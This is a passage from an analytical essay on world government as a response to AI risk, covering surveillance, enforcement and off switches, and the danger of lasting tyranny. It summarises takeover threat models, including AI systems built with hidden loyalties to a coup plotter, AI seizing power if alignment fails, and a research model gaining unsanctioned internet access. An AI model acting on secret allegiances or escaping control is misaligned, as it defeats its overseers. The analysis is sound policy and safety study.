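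The argument also suggests that a shared culture might do far more to prevent a first strike between powerful states than to reduce the danger from easy weapons. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to cause mass destruction might reduce the danger from easy weapons by only 5% or 10%, since a sufficiently powerful weapon needs only one willing user. But he points out that a first strike would be much less of a worry if the few powerful states involved felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

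To show what preventive policing might require, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI analyzes the recordings and alerts an officer if it detects something suspicious. At $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world economic output. Governments would have to build it in advance, because a dangerous discovery might leave them only days or hours to react. A tyrant would also find such a system very useful.

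Bostrom considers it an open question whether there is a technology that would by default destroy the civilization that invents it, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that there is not. The possibility gives humanity a reason to strengthen policing and global governance, but he does not judge whether this reason outweighs the dangers of doing so. His argument does not require a full world state, because a single superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency could in theory provide the necessary governance.

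### Whether a government would use its powers well

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a reply to Bostrom, Tabarrok argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. His central objection is that a government able to reduce a danger may not want to. Most countries could stop subsidising fossil fuels and wasteful farming, for example, but they continue because the small groups that benefit lobby hard. A world government could spread such costs over more taxpayers, and each voter would have less influence on it.

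Tabarrok also expects a world government to develop dangerous technology itself. It would want powerful weapons to deter rebels and powerful AI to watch its citizens. It might block useful inventions that threatened its position, including vaccines or other defences that could make an otherwise catastrophic technology harmless. If it misjudged a technology, no independent country could develop the remedy. He thinks governments are more likely to fund military AI or protect large AI companies than to slow AI development for everyone's benefit.

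Part of this criticism attacks a stronger claim than Bostrom made. He argued that humanity lacks certain powers and acknowledged that a government could abuse them, but he did not recommend a surveillance state all things considered. Tabarrok hopes for technological remedies, but inventing a vaccine at the same time as a virus would not necessarily keep people safe, because an attacker may need to release the virus only once, while the vaccine has to reach billions of people.

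These replies do not refute the main objection. A world government's ability to stop reckless AI projects is no evidence that it would, and the subsidies are good evidence that governments often neglect widely shared harms. But governments sometimes act to prevent them. Bostrom notes that only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly because of treaties and efforts to prevent their spread, and that governments phased out the industrial gases that were destroying the ozone layer. Tabarrok himself accepts that moderate international policing of the most dangerous technologies could reduce some risks. His argument is therefore much stronger against watching everyone than against inspecting a limited number of large data centres.

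### One decision or many

Even well-meaning developers can be dangerous if each decides alone. Suppose that several laboratories could each release an AI system that would in fact cause a disaster. They all want to avoid disaster, but each has a probability p of wrongly judging the system safe. If N laboratories judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

At p = 5%, the chance is 23% with five laboratories and 64% with twenty. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse", in which the most mistaken laboratory decides for everyone, however careful the others are. Something similar happened in the late 1970s, when the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the US Department of Energy. The article's writer believed that the secrecy was harmful.

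A single authority with the same 5% error rate would make the mistake only 5% of the time. But it could also wrongly forbid something valuable, such as a safe system that would cure diseases. Suppose that each laboratory or authority has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting such a system. A single authority would then deprive the world of it 30% of the time, while five laboratories free to decide for themselves would do so only if all five rejected it, which is very unlikely.

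| Who decides | Dangerous system released | Valuable system blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty independent laboratories | 64% | Almost 0% |
| Five independent laboratories | 23% | 0.2% |
| One authority with one judge | 5% | 30% |
| One authority, majority vote of five independent judges | 0.1% | 16% |

The error rates are illustrative, but the last row shows that a world government would do much better to collect several opinions than to rely on one. This works only if the judges are independent, because five experts with the same training, employer and assumptions may all make the same mistake. The United States had sole charge of its Castle Bravo bomb test in 1954, and its scientists expected an explosion of about 6 megatons because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. The explosion reached 15 megatons, and its fallout poisoned nearby islanders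 and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

### What enforcement would involve

Barnett and Scher propose that governments build an "off switch" for AI, the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous development if they decide to. They favour later using it for a "halt", which would suspend the most advanced AI work worldwide until researchers had good reason to believe they could continue safely. That might take decades. They argue that even people who doubt that AI will escape human control have reason to want the off switch, because it would also help against terrorism and international instability.

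Such a system would probably start with computer chips. Training the most advanced AI takes many thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to find than a research idea or a computer file. An authority would need to do at least four things:

- Count the chips as they leave the factory and keep track of who owns them.
- License large data centres and inspect them, to check that the owners are not secretly training a forbidden system.
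- Protect finished models from theft. The file of numbers that makes up a trained model, known as its weights, can run on other people's computers once someone has copied it.
- Decide in advance who can order a halt, how quickly data centres must obey, and what happens if they refuse.

Much about how to enforce such limits is still unsolved. Barnett and Scher's agenda contains about 400 research questions, including which computing power an authority would have to monitor during a halt and what it could control besides chips and security. They also acknowledge that a halt would be hard to carry out, would delay AI's benefits and would not be a complete strategy.

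A world government could enforce limits more easily because it could apply one set of rules to every chip factory and send inspectors to any data centre without negotiating for access. Companies might still fear that inspectors would leak their trade secrets, but no country would have to fear that inspections would expose it to invasion. However, there would no longer be rival states spying on each other's AI projects, with a strong motive to expose a dangerous one. A world state would have to rely instead on its own inspectors, independent scientists and employees willing to report wrongdoing.

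### What the pauses of 2026 achieved

Events in 2026 show how much a company or a national government can do alone. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026), OpenAI announced on 18 August a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by rewarding it for good results. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, the company suspended all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains such models without live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

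A leading developer can therefore stop its most advanced work quickly when it wants to, and the technical part of an off switch already exists within one company. But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and restart, and its pauses did not bind any competitor. Eleven days is also short compared with the decades a halt might need.

Later in the year, the US government tried to slow research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the government about cryptographic weaknesses they had found. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Digg summarised the report in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). On 5 December the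 companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards, but did not announce a pause.

This was a request, not an order, so it does not show the limits of American legal power. The directive that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June shows that the government can be much more forceful. But even a binding order would have applied only to companies within the government's reach. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) against slowing the research, partly because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. A world government could issue the same order everywhere, which would answer her concern about other countries, but it could not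 be sure of reaching every small group that might make the discovery.

### When small groups can build dangerous AI

Controls on chips and data centres work best while dangerous AI is expensive. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a doctoral-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent, about 750 times less.

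These figures describe the cost of using AI, and the cost of training a new system may fall at a different rate. If it also fell 13-fold a year, a project that costs $100 million now would cost about $600,000 in two years and $46,000 in three. An authority that began by inspecting a few hundred large data centres would then have to look for small groups with ordinary budgets. In Bostrom's terms, global governance would no longer be enough to solve the problem. Preventive policing would also be needed, and the authority might have to watch almost everyone.

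A world government could delay this change by limiting chip production or restricting research that makes training cheaper. Restricting research would be harder to enforce, because researchers can share an idea without moving any equipment. Unless scientists used the delay to develop better defences or safer AI, the government would eventually have to choose between accepting the danger and greatly expanding surveillance.

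### Who would inspect the government

Enforcement is also weak where the government itself is the developer. The UN agency in Oppenheimer's plan would have researched atomic weapons and prevented others from doing so. Bostrom suggests that a global institution might keep nuclear weapons in case a state tried to rebuild its arsenal. A world government could similarly decide that it needed the most advanced AI to detect illegal projects. Its inspectors would then have to report on their own employer, which might be in a hurry and regard criticism as a security threat.

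Bostrom proposes "structured transparency" as a partial safeguard for surveillance systems. Several independent parties would have to give permission before a system could operate, and officials would see only the information they needed. A world state could apply the same principle to its AI laboratories by letting courts, provincial governments and outside scientists inspect them and stop projects. This would protect the public only as long as the government could not replace the people who held these powers.

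## How a world state could turn into a lasting tyranny

If a world government replaced its inspectors and judges with loyalists, its citizens could only hope that the resulting tyranny did not last. Past tyrannies have ended or become milder because other countries defeated them, freer neighbours set an example, people left, or their leaders died. A world state would remove all of these checks except the death of leaders, and advanced AI might weaken that check too.

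The worst form of tyranny is totalitarianism, in which a regime tries to control nearly all of life. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considered whether such a regime could become permanent. He cites estimates that the Soviet Union killed about 20 million civilians, Nazi Germany 25 million and Maoist China 65 million. He argues that these regimes needed only a small part of this violence to stay in power and used the rest to turn ordinary people into willing servants of the state. A totalitarian regime that had removed the usual causes of its own fall would be "stable totalitarianism". Ordinary dictatorships have less ambitious aims and have generally lasted longer, so a lasting world tyranny might not be totalitarian.

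### What has ended past tyrannies

Nazi Germany fell after 12 years because other countries defeated it. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy than he did. Caplan therefore thinks Hitler would have ruled for life if he had been less aggressive abroad.

Stalin and Mao ruled for life, and their regimes became milder under their successors. Nikita Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers and killed far fewer people than Stalin had. Deng Xiaoping in effect returned Chinese farming to private hands and reduced the role of Maoist ideology in daily life. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took over the Soviet Union in 1985, began moderate reforms but lost control of them, and the country broke up in 1991. Caplan points out that Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of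 people, and that reform began when conditions were comparatively good, so popular suffering does not explain these changes. He concludes that totalitarian rule ended because new leaders no longer wanted to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain it.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) mentions a much older attempt to lock in the future that also failed once power passed to successors. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god but Aten and gave his monuments names that meant they would stand forever. After he died, Egyptians slowly returned to their old religion and tore down many of his monuments.

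New leaders often change course, and Caplan thinks the most important reason was the existence of freer countries. Senior Communists travelled abroad more than other citizens, saw that people there were richer and happier, and lost faith in their own system. A regime can protect its future leaders from such doubts by cutting off contact with foreigners, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But it then stops learning from the rest of the world and falls behind, until its neighbours can overthrow it at little risk. Totalitarian regimes therefore have to choose between keeping their successors loyal and keeping up with their rivals.

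A totalitarian world state would escape this dilemma. Its officials would have no direct evidence that people could live better under another system, and it could stagnate without rivals overtaking it. Stagnation might even help it survive, because forbidding all change is much simpler than working out which changes are dangerous.

People can also escape a bad government by leaving. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, calls this "foot voting" and considers it in some ways better than voting in elections. One vote almost never decides an election, so most voters have little reason to study the issues, but a family choosing where to live will get what it chooses and so has a strong reason to compare places carefully. Emigration also puts pressure on governments, because they compete for workers and investment. People living under a bad world government would have no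 other country to move to.

Somin concedes that a world state might open the borders between its regions, which would make it easier to leave a badly run province. This freedom would be valuable, but it would not help anyone escape the central government.

Bostrom lists similar protections in his note on the singleton. If a state fails badly, other states may overtake or invade it, its people may leave, and it may absorb technology or political ideas from more successful societies. None of this would happen in a bad singleton. He suggests that a good singleton could reduce the danger by preserving different societies within its borders. Those societies could learn from each other what works, but a central government that turned bad might abolish them.

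A would-be despot in a world state would also have no foreign enemy to blame, according to Herb Kahler, a reader who replied when Caplan summarised his argument on the economics site Econlib (2005). Hitler, for example, blamed Germany's troubles on reparations imposed from abroad. Kahler also thought that a global federation would have only police forces, with no established army for a despot to corrupt.

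This is a fair point, but rulers can find enemies at home. A government that searches for hidden AI projects would always have suspects. Caplan argues that the risk of totalitarianism rises whenever a large movement believes that a grave danger demands great sacrifices. A world state founded to prevent an AI catastrophe would start with such a belief, whether or not it was correct.

### Caplan's estimates

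Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He also said how his estimate would change in different circumstances:

| Assumption | Chance of lasting world totalitarianism |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
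| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

The gap between 0.1% and 25% exaggerates the effect of unification because it is partly a matter of definition. A world government of any kind can hardly exist while the number of independent countries stays the same, and the 0.1% excludes the chance that several countries separately become lasting tyrannies. The 25% is more informative because Caplan thought countries would unite democratically or not at all, which makes it close to an estimate of how likely a democratic world state would be to decay into lasting totalitarianism. If the 5% refers only to worlds in which all countries have united, he must have seen about a 20% chance of unification, since a quarter of 20% is 5%.

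Caplan acknowledged that these numbers are guesses, and he made them long before today's AI systems existed. After the book appeared, he wrote on Econlib that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility. Somin would put the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two at far less than 50%, even if a world government came into being. But he thinks a world democracy would be more fragile than the democracies of North America and Western Europe, because most of its citizens would have little or no experience of living in a democracy.

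### Soldiers and officials who need no persuading

Even without foreign rivals, a tyrant would depend on other people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, explains that rulers need soldiers to carry out their orders, officials to run the government, and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people may refuse, and their reluctance to follow illegal or immoral orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. If AI systems could do all of this work, one person might control a country without anyone's consent.

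Forethought identifies three ways in which AI could make a coup easier:

- Open loyalty. Leaders replace their staff with AI systems that obey them personally. For example, an army under pressure might buy robot soldiers that follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict.
- Secret loyalty. The head of an AI project orders its systems to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation, which passes it on to later ones. An army eventually uses these systems without knowing whom they really serve.
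- Exclusive access. A few people keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to design weapons, plan a takeover or hack into the army's robots.

A plotter would not need to control the whole army. Some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening. After an AI-assisted coup, strikes and civil disobedience might achieve little, and the new ruler could replace the people who had helped.

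A world state would reduce military competition, one of the pressures behind this danger. Forethought expects such competition to make armies deploy autonomous weapons before they are safe. A government without foreign rivals could take its time, though it might still hurry during a rebellion or a pandemic.

But a world state could make the danger worse by putting all advanced AI development into one project. A single project with a long lead could build systems that no outsider had the skill to check, and its leaders could use capabilities that nobody else had. Forethought therefore advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless this is necessary to reduce other risks, and to buy military AI from several suppliers. A central project might reduce the risk of a race but increase the risk of a coup. A world state could avoid some of this trade-off by keeping several independent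 laboratories under common rules.

### Surveillance of the ruling class

AI could also make possible the constant surveillance that Bostrom imagined. Caplan thinks ordinary surveillance would add little to a regime's lifespan, because totalitarian regimes were already very stable while their leaders remained committed. After Stalin, for example, the Soviet Union kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The greater threat to these regimes was an official who privately doubted the system and rose to the top.

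Technology that could find such people would be more dangerous. In 2008 Caplan imagined brain scans or genetic tests that would keep independent thinkers out of the ruling party. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a nearer possibility, since researchers are already testing whether AI can detect lies accurately. If it could, a regime might question every candidate for high office about their real beliefs, and a future Gorbachev would be much less likely to reach power.

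The same technology could also protect a democracy by exposing officials who were planning a coup, so its effect would depend on who was allowed to question whom.

### Values that do not change with each generation

Even a ruler who controlled every official would eventually die, but it is unclear how much this limits dictators. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. That average includes many weak rulers who fall for other reasons, so the finding does not necessarily conflict with Caplan's emphasis on succession. A ruler with a 10% chance of being overthrown each year would last about ten years on average, even if he never aged. If AI reduced that chance to 0.1%, he would last about a thousand years on average if he did not age, so ageing would become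 the main limit on his rule.

A regime might last without an immortal ruler. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could enable an institution to pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They say the institution would have to preserve its values, keep acting on them, and stop anyone from interfering.

Preserving information is the easiest part. Written laws and scriptures record only some of what their authors believed, so later readers have to guess how to apply them. An AI system could store a much fuller account of the founders' views and answer questions about new cases. The institution could keep copies in many places and correct any copy that differed from the majority. If each copy has a 1% chance of containing a particular error, a majority of three copies will contain it about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001%. These figures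 assume that the errors are independent, so the institution would have to keep the copies where one earthquake could not destroy them all.

Keeping AI systems faithful to those values is harder. A system that governs a changing world has to learn, and what it learns might change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions:

- Restore working systems frequently to an earlier state that the institution has tested thoroughly.
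- When a difficult case arises, start several fresh copies of the original system, present the evidence to each in a different order, and let them discuss it and vote.
- Have systems that have learned little supervise those that have learned a great deal.
- Avoid any argument or discovery that repeatedly makes the systems disagree.

An institution that was extremely afraid of change could stop philosophical inquiry, or even all technological progress. In a divided world, this would be dangerous for a country because others would overtake it. A world state would not have that problem, so it could take precautions that would ruin a country with rivals.

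An institution that already dominated the world could also prevent interference more easily. It could build loyal AI systems in far greater numbers than its opponents, and watch for anyone who tried to make powerful weapons or set up a rival power.

Finnveden and colleagues are more confident that an institution could store its values and defend itself than that it could keep its AI systems faithful. They claim that this would be possible, not that anyone is likely to do it. Their argument also depends on someone solving the alignment problem, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. If nobody solves it, they expect AI systems to take power for themselves, so a human tyrant could not rely on them.

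Research that makes AI more obedient reduces the risk that humanity will lose control of it, but also makes it more useful to a dictator. A lasting tyranny might need only a fairly easy kind of alignment, because AI of roughly human ability would be enough, the regime could ban less reliable AI systems that competed with its own, and its systems would not have to share its values exactly.

### Why the length of a tyranny matters so much

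A simple model shows how the durability of tyranny affects the long-term risk. Suppose that a democratic world state has a chance p of becoming a tyranny each year, and that a tyranny has a chance r of ending each year. Let T be the share of time that the world spends under tyranny in the long run. Democracy can fall only while it exists, so in an average year the chance of a fall is p(1 − T). The chance that a tyranny ends is rT. Falls and recoveries must balance over a long period, because each must happen before the other can happen again:

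p(1 − T) = rT

This gives

T = p/(p + r)

The next table assumes that the world state begins as a democracy and that p is 0.1%, so democracy lasts a thousand years on average.

| Yearly chance that tyranny ends (r) | Average length of a tyranny | Chance of tyranny after 100 years | Chance of tyranny after 1,000 years | Long-run share of time under tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 years | 4% | 5% | 5% |
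| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 9% | 61% | 91% |
| 0 | Permanent | 10% | 63% | 100% |

Democracy is equally stable in every row, but the long-run share of time under tyranny ranges from 5% to 100%. The rows differ little in the first century, because tyranny has probably not begun yet. The founders of a world state could therefore see it work well all their lives and still leave their descendants with a very high risk of tyranny.

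The formula depends only on the ratio of p to r, so making democracy ten times less likely to fall each year would help as much as making tyrannies ten times shorter. The durability of tyranny deserves more attention because AI might change it by a much larger factor. If tyrannies last 10,000 years on average, halving the chance that democracy falls reduces the long-run share of time under tyranny only from 91% to 83%. If they last 50 years, even a democracy ten times as fragile, with a 1% chance of falling each year, would spend only 33% of the time under tyranny.

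Somin uses that 1% figure to show how small risks accumulate. It implies a 63% chance that democracy would fall within a century. Somin gives 37%, which is the chance that it would survive.

If tyranny could become permanent, a world state with any constant yearly chance of falling into it would eventually do so. Finnveden and colleagues make the general point that a society with a fixed yearly chance of entering a stable state will eventually enter one. But that state could be a good one. They suggest that an institution might protect itself against all changes except those made in ways it approves of, such as through democratic votes and moral reflection. AI systems could, for instance, refuse to help a president who cancelled an election. If such systems and other constitutional safeguards cut p, the yearly chance of falling into tyranny, to 0.001%, the long-run share of tyranny would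 be only 9% even if each tyranny lasted 10,000 years.

The model is too simple to forecast anything, since it treats both chances as constant. A regime could start with enough control to last a few decades, then use that time to make itself more secure. In that case r would fall as the tyranny aged, and the regime would be most vulnerable in its early years. The model also includes only one government. In a divided world, each country has its own chances of falling into tyranny and recovering, and when one falls, others can help free it.

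### Whether dictatorships are likely to last

Many dictatorships have become democracies, which is a reason to doubt that politics naturally ends in tyranny. According to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, the research institute V-Dem classifies every country before 1849 as an autocracy because so few people could vote. V-Dem's more recent data include 91 democracies. By V-Dem's standard, the earliest of these had no existing democracy to imitate, which suggests that reform does not always need an outside example. New technology has sometimes helped reform. Photocopiers and fax machines, for instance, helped people in the Soviet bloc organise resistance and learn about life elsewhere.

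80,000 Hours roughly estimated the chance of stable totalitarianism arising over the next century at less than 1%. A totalitarian regime would have to emerge, dominate much of the world, and then entrench itself against every future threat. Even if technology made permanent rule possible and a dictator attempted it, 80,000 Hours put the chance of success at 5%.

These low numbers do not transfer easily to a world state. A dictator who captured a world government would dominate the world without having to conquer anyone. 80,000 Hours also chose the 5% partly because it expects other countries to resist, and a world state would have no other countries. The spread of democracy since 1849 is also weak evidence about regimes that could replace their soldiers and officials with loyal machines. It does show that familiar kinds of autocracy often end, so the case for expecting a permanent one depends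 heavily on what AI will be able to do.

The economist Robin Hanson raised a different doubt in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply to the philosopher William MacAskill. He expects that even a power that ruled the Earth for a very long time would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so its rule would not be eternal. This counts against the claim that such rule could last trillions of years, but a tyranny of a thousand years would still be a disaster for the people who lived under it.

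### Whether competing states are already a form of lock-in

Some supporters of world government answer that humanity is already locked into a rivalry between countries. They argue that no country can safely leave the race for power and dangerous technology while the others stay in it. The rivalry continues even when governments and ideologies change, and no election in a single country can end it. On this view, refusing to form a world state still leaves humanity locked into a system that could end in war or an uncontrolled AI.

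Rivalry between states is hard to escape, as the failure of the Baruch Plan showed, but it is not locked in. Finnveden and colleagues say that a feature of the world becomes locked in when earlier uncertainty about its long-run future largely disappears. The future of the state system is still uncertain, and people who campaign for a world government must believe that it can change. Within that system, people have also replaced monarchies, abolished slavery and freed colonies. A stable tyranny would prevent such reforms as well as keep itself in power.

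The argument is stronger when it concerns what rivalry might lead to, because a divided world may not keep its options open for long. Finnveden and colleagues count human extinction as a form of lock-in, since nobody would be left to reverse it. Competition could also gradually settle the future in ways nobody chose. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that about a third of the variance in how good or bad the future might be will disappear this century, and he expects most of that reduction to come from causes other than extinction or an AI takeover.

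Hanson notes that MacAskill wants civilisation to create a central power strong enough to halt change for a while and limit competition between values. This would give people time to think about which values should prevail before competition determined the outcome. But such a power is the kind of authority Caplan fears, and its leaders might extend the pause indefinitely.

### Whether one power could seize a divided world

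A tyrant might not need a world state to rule the world. Forethought warns that very rapid AI progress could give one country extreme dominance over all the others, and that the leader of a coup there might then eventually control the rest of the world.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* shows with a small calculation how a modest lead could become overwhelming. Suppose that AI makes economic growth accelerate, so that an economy's size at time t is e^(t²). A leading country follows the same path as its rival but is one unit of time ahead. The ratio between their economies is then

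e^((t + 1)² − t²) = e^(2t + 1)

At t = 1 the leader's economy is about 20 times as large as its rival's, and at t = 2 about 150 times. Under ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would stay the same. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concludes that a country or coalition that became much more powerful than everyone else combined could become a world government in practice, even if no one had agreed to it.

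Caplan thought this route, which Bostrom had described in his note on the singleton, was highly implausible. He expected modern communications to spread any breakthrough before its inventors could use it to take over the world. This is a reason to worry less about a secret invention, but it doesn't resolve the problem in the calculation, where the rival has the same technology and still falls further behind. However, the calculation assumes that growth keeps accelerating until the gap is enormous. Shortages of energy or materials could stop the acceleration sooner, and rivals could attack or form an alliance while they were still strong enough.

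Bostrom also suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the present system does. If such a government controlled AI development everywhere, no country could use a lead in AI to conquer the others. Caplan replied that the danger would come later, when the democratic government decayed and no free country remained outside it. Both points can be true, because a world state could block conquest by a single country while making a coup in its own capital far more valuable to the plotters. In a divided world, plotters who seized power at home would still have to defeat the other powers to rule the world.

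The other powers would also have to be free for their example to help. Caplan thinks a world split among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's novel *1984*, could be very stable too. Officials who travelled abroad would find the same poverty and fear as at home, and each regime would only have to keep pace with other stagnant ones. The main danger to these regimes would be secession, because each new country might liberalise and make the rest look bad.

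## What large unified states did with technology and power

The closest historical evidence for how a world state might behave comes from governments that ruled a whole region and had few equals nearby. Japan and China are the most useful examples, and two of their decisions are famous cases of a government giving up a technology it already had.

### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

European-style firearms reached Japan in about 1543, when feudal lords were fighting a series of wars that lasted more than a century. Japanese smiths soon copied the guns in large numbers, and gunners made up about 30% of the forces that invaded Korea in 1592. By then the warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi had united the country. The Tokugawa family ruled Japan from 1603 as shoguns, or military rulers. After they crushed a rebellion in 1638, the country had no serious civil war for more than two centuries.

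Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, made this period famous with his book *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). According to a summary in Kirkus Reviews, Perrin wrote that Japanese weapons were arguably better than European ones by 1575, but that after 1637 the Japanese turned away from guns for over 200 years. Perrin took this as evidence that a society can choose to reverse progress in weapons.

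Japanese historians reject the story. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) sets out their evidence that people of every class kept firearms. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain, the territory of one feudal lord, owned more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors owned 200. Villagers used them to hunt and to protect their crops from boars and deer. Hideyoshi had ordered farmers in 1588 to hand over all their weapons, but his officials mainly wanted to stop them carrying swords, which marked a man as a warrior. After the rebellion, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and his successor gave them back in 1639.

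But Japanese gunmaking did decline. The Japanese kept their guns but stopped fighting wars with them and largely stopped improving them. The shogunate controlled production and placed few orders, and the number of gunsmiths in Sakai, one of the main centres, fell from 67 in 1695 to about 20 in 1715. In 1721, a Dutch captain gave the shogun a flintlock, a newer type of gun, but the design never spread.

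Enomoto's explanation for the peace is more relevant to AI than Perrin's. Before unification, villagers had to defend themselves against bandits and aggressive neighbours. Hideyoshi settled boundary disputes between lords and had courts hear quarrels between villages, so people had less need to carry weapons. In a 1610 ordinance, the shogunate also threatened to kill everyone in any village that used guns, spears or bows in a dispute over land or water. Lords and villagers had an informal understanding that neither would shoot at the other, even during protests. Villages helped decide who could use a gun, and one refused a man because he seemed selfish.

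Unification reduced the demand for weapons as well as the supply, much as a world state might remove a country's reason to race to build AI. But the shoguns could tolerate guns in the villages because one misused gun would kill only a few people. A government could not safely tolerate an AI system that helped users make a pandemic virus, because punishment would come too late.

Perrin also thought the Japanese had proved that people can live prosperous, civilised lives without economic growth. The historian Watt (1979), in *a giant step back*, could not see how the case proved that. The military harm is clearer. American warships arrived in 1853 to demand that Japan open its ports, and the shogunate was too weak to refuse. It had to let the domains rearm, and two of them led the revolt that ended its rule in 1868. A world state would face no foreign fleet, so it could probably keep up such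 restraint longer, but it might still face provinces that rebuilt their own forces.

### The end of the Ming voyages

Between 1405 and 1433, China's Ming dynasty sent seven fleets under the admiral Zheng He as far as India, Arabia and East Africa. According to Chinese records, the first carried more than 27,000 people, compared with about 90 on Columbus's Atlantic crossing in 1492. A new emperor halted the voyages in 1424, and his successor allowed only one more. Officials objected to the cost, distrusted the palace eunuchs who ran the fleets, and worried more about the Mongols to the north.

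The geographer Jared Diamond used China's history to argue against political unity in general. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) quotes him as writing that in China "a decision by one despot could and repeatedly did halt innovation". In Europe, an explorer whom one ruler turned down could try another. After Portugal rejected Columbus, he went to the Spanish monarchs, who also refused him before they changed their minds.

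Columbus's voyage went ahead because one court out of several eventually said yes. Portugal's experts were right that he had badly underestimated the distance to Asia, and he survived only because a continent unknown to him was in the way. The voyage brought great wealth to Europe, but disease, conquest and slavery to the peoples of the Americas. A united Europe might have passed up the voyage and its wealth, which would have spared the Americas at least for a while. The difference between a united Europe and one with several courts resembles the difference between one authority over AI and several laboratories that each decide alone.

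The end of Zheng He's voyages is limited evidence about banning a technology. His fleets mostly followed known trade routes to display the emperor's power and collect tribute, so the court gave up little that it valued by stopping them. The same government went on making guns because it still had enemies to fight. It was also much less successful at controlling private ships. The dynasty's founder had banned private overseas trade decades before Zheng He sailed, but smugglers ignored the ban because the trade was profitable, and the government legalised much of it in 1567. Advanced AI would be profitable too, so a world government might find it easy to close its own laboratory but much harder to stop everyone else.

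### Unified China and divided Europe

A single authority ruled China for 1,008 years between AD 0 and 1800. After Rome fell, no empire held a large part of Europe together for more than a few decades, and by 1300 the continent had 114 independent states. Ko and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to the direction invaders came from.

The model treats a continent as a line of length 1, with people spread evenly along it and governed by either one or two states. Each state chooses where to put its capital and how much to invest in its army, M. The army costs θM², where θ is a constant, so doubling M quadruples the cost. At a distance t from the capital, the army's strength is M − βt², where β measures how hard it is to project force. Invaders can come from one or both ends of the line, and people revolt if too few of them are protected.

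An empire has difficulty defending two frontiers at once. If the continent is modeled as a line and the empire's capital is in the middle, its army travels twice as far to either frontier as the armies of two states with capitals a quarter of the way in from each end, and it loses four times as much strength on the way. But if all the invaders come from one end, an empire can put its capital near that end and pay for the army with the whole continent's taxes.

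China's gravest threat came from nomads on the grasslands to the north. In the years between 221 BC and 1911 when China was united, its capital was Changan or Beijing 84% of the time. Both cities were close to the threatened frontier and far from the richest regions. Europe faced Vikings from the north, Arabs from the south and Magyars from the east.

The model also implies that a united continent should have lower taxes in peacetime but suffer more in a severe attack. An empire without outside enemies needs no army, while rival states arm against each other even if no outsider threatens them. But when invaders threaten, an empire protects only as many people as it must to prevent a revolt. Rival states may protect more, because the armies they raise against each other also keep invaders out.

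The historical figures broadly fit this pattern:

| Measure | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Tax per person in 1750, in grams of silver | 11.8 | 58.0 |
| The same tax as a share of the cost of bare subsistence | 6% | 27% |
| Wars before 1750 with more than 5 million estimated deaths | 5 | 2 |

China's population fell by about 30 million, or roughly a third, between 1223 and 1292, during and after the Mongol invasions. It may have fallen by up to another quarter when the Mongol dynasty collapsed. After the fall of Rome, Europe had only one continent-wide population collapse, the Black Death.

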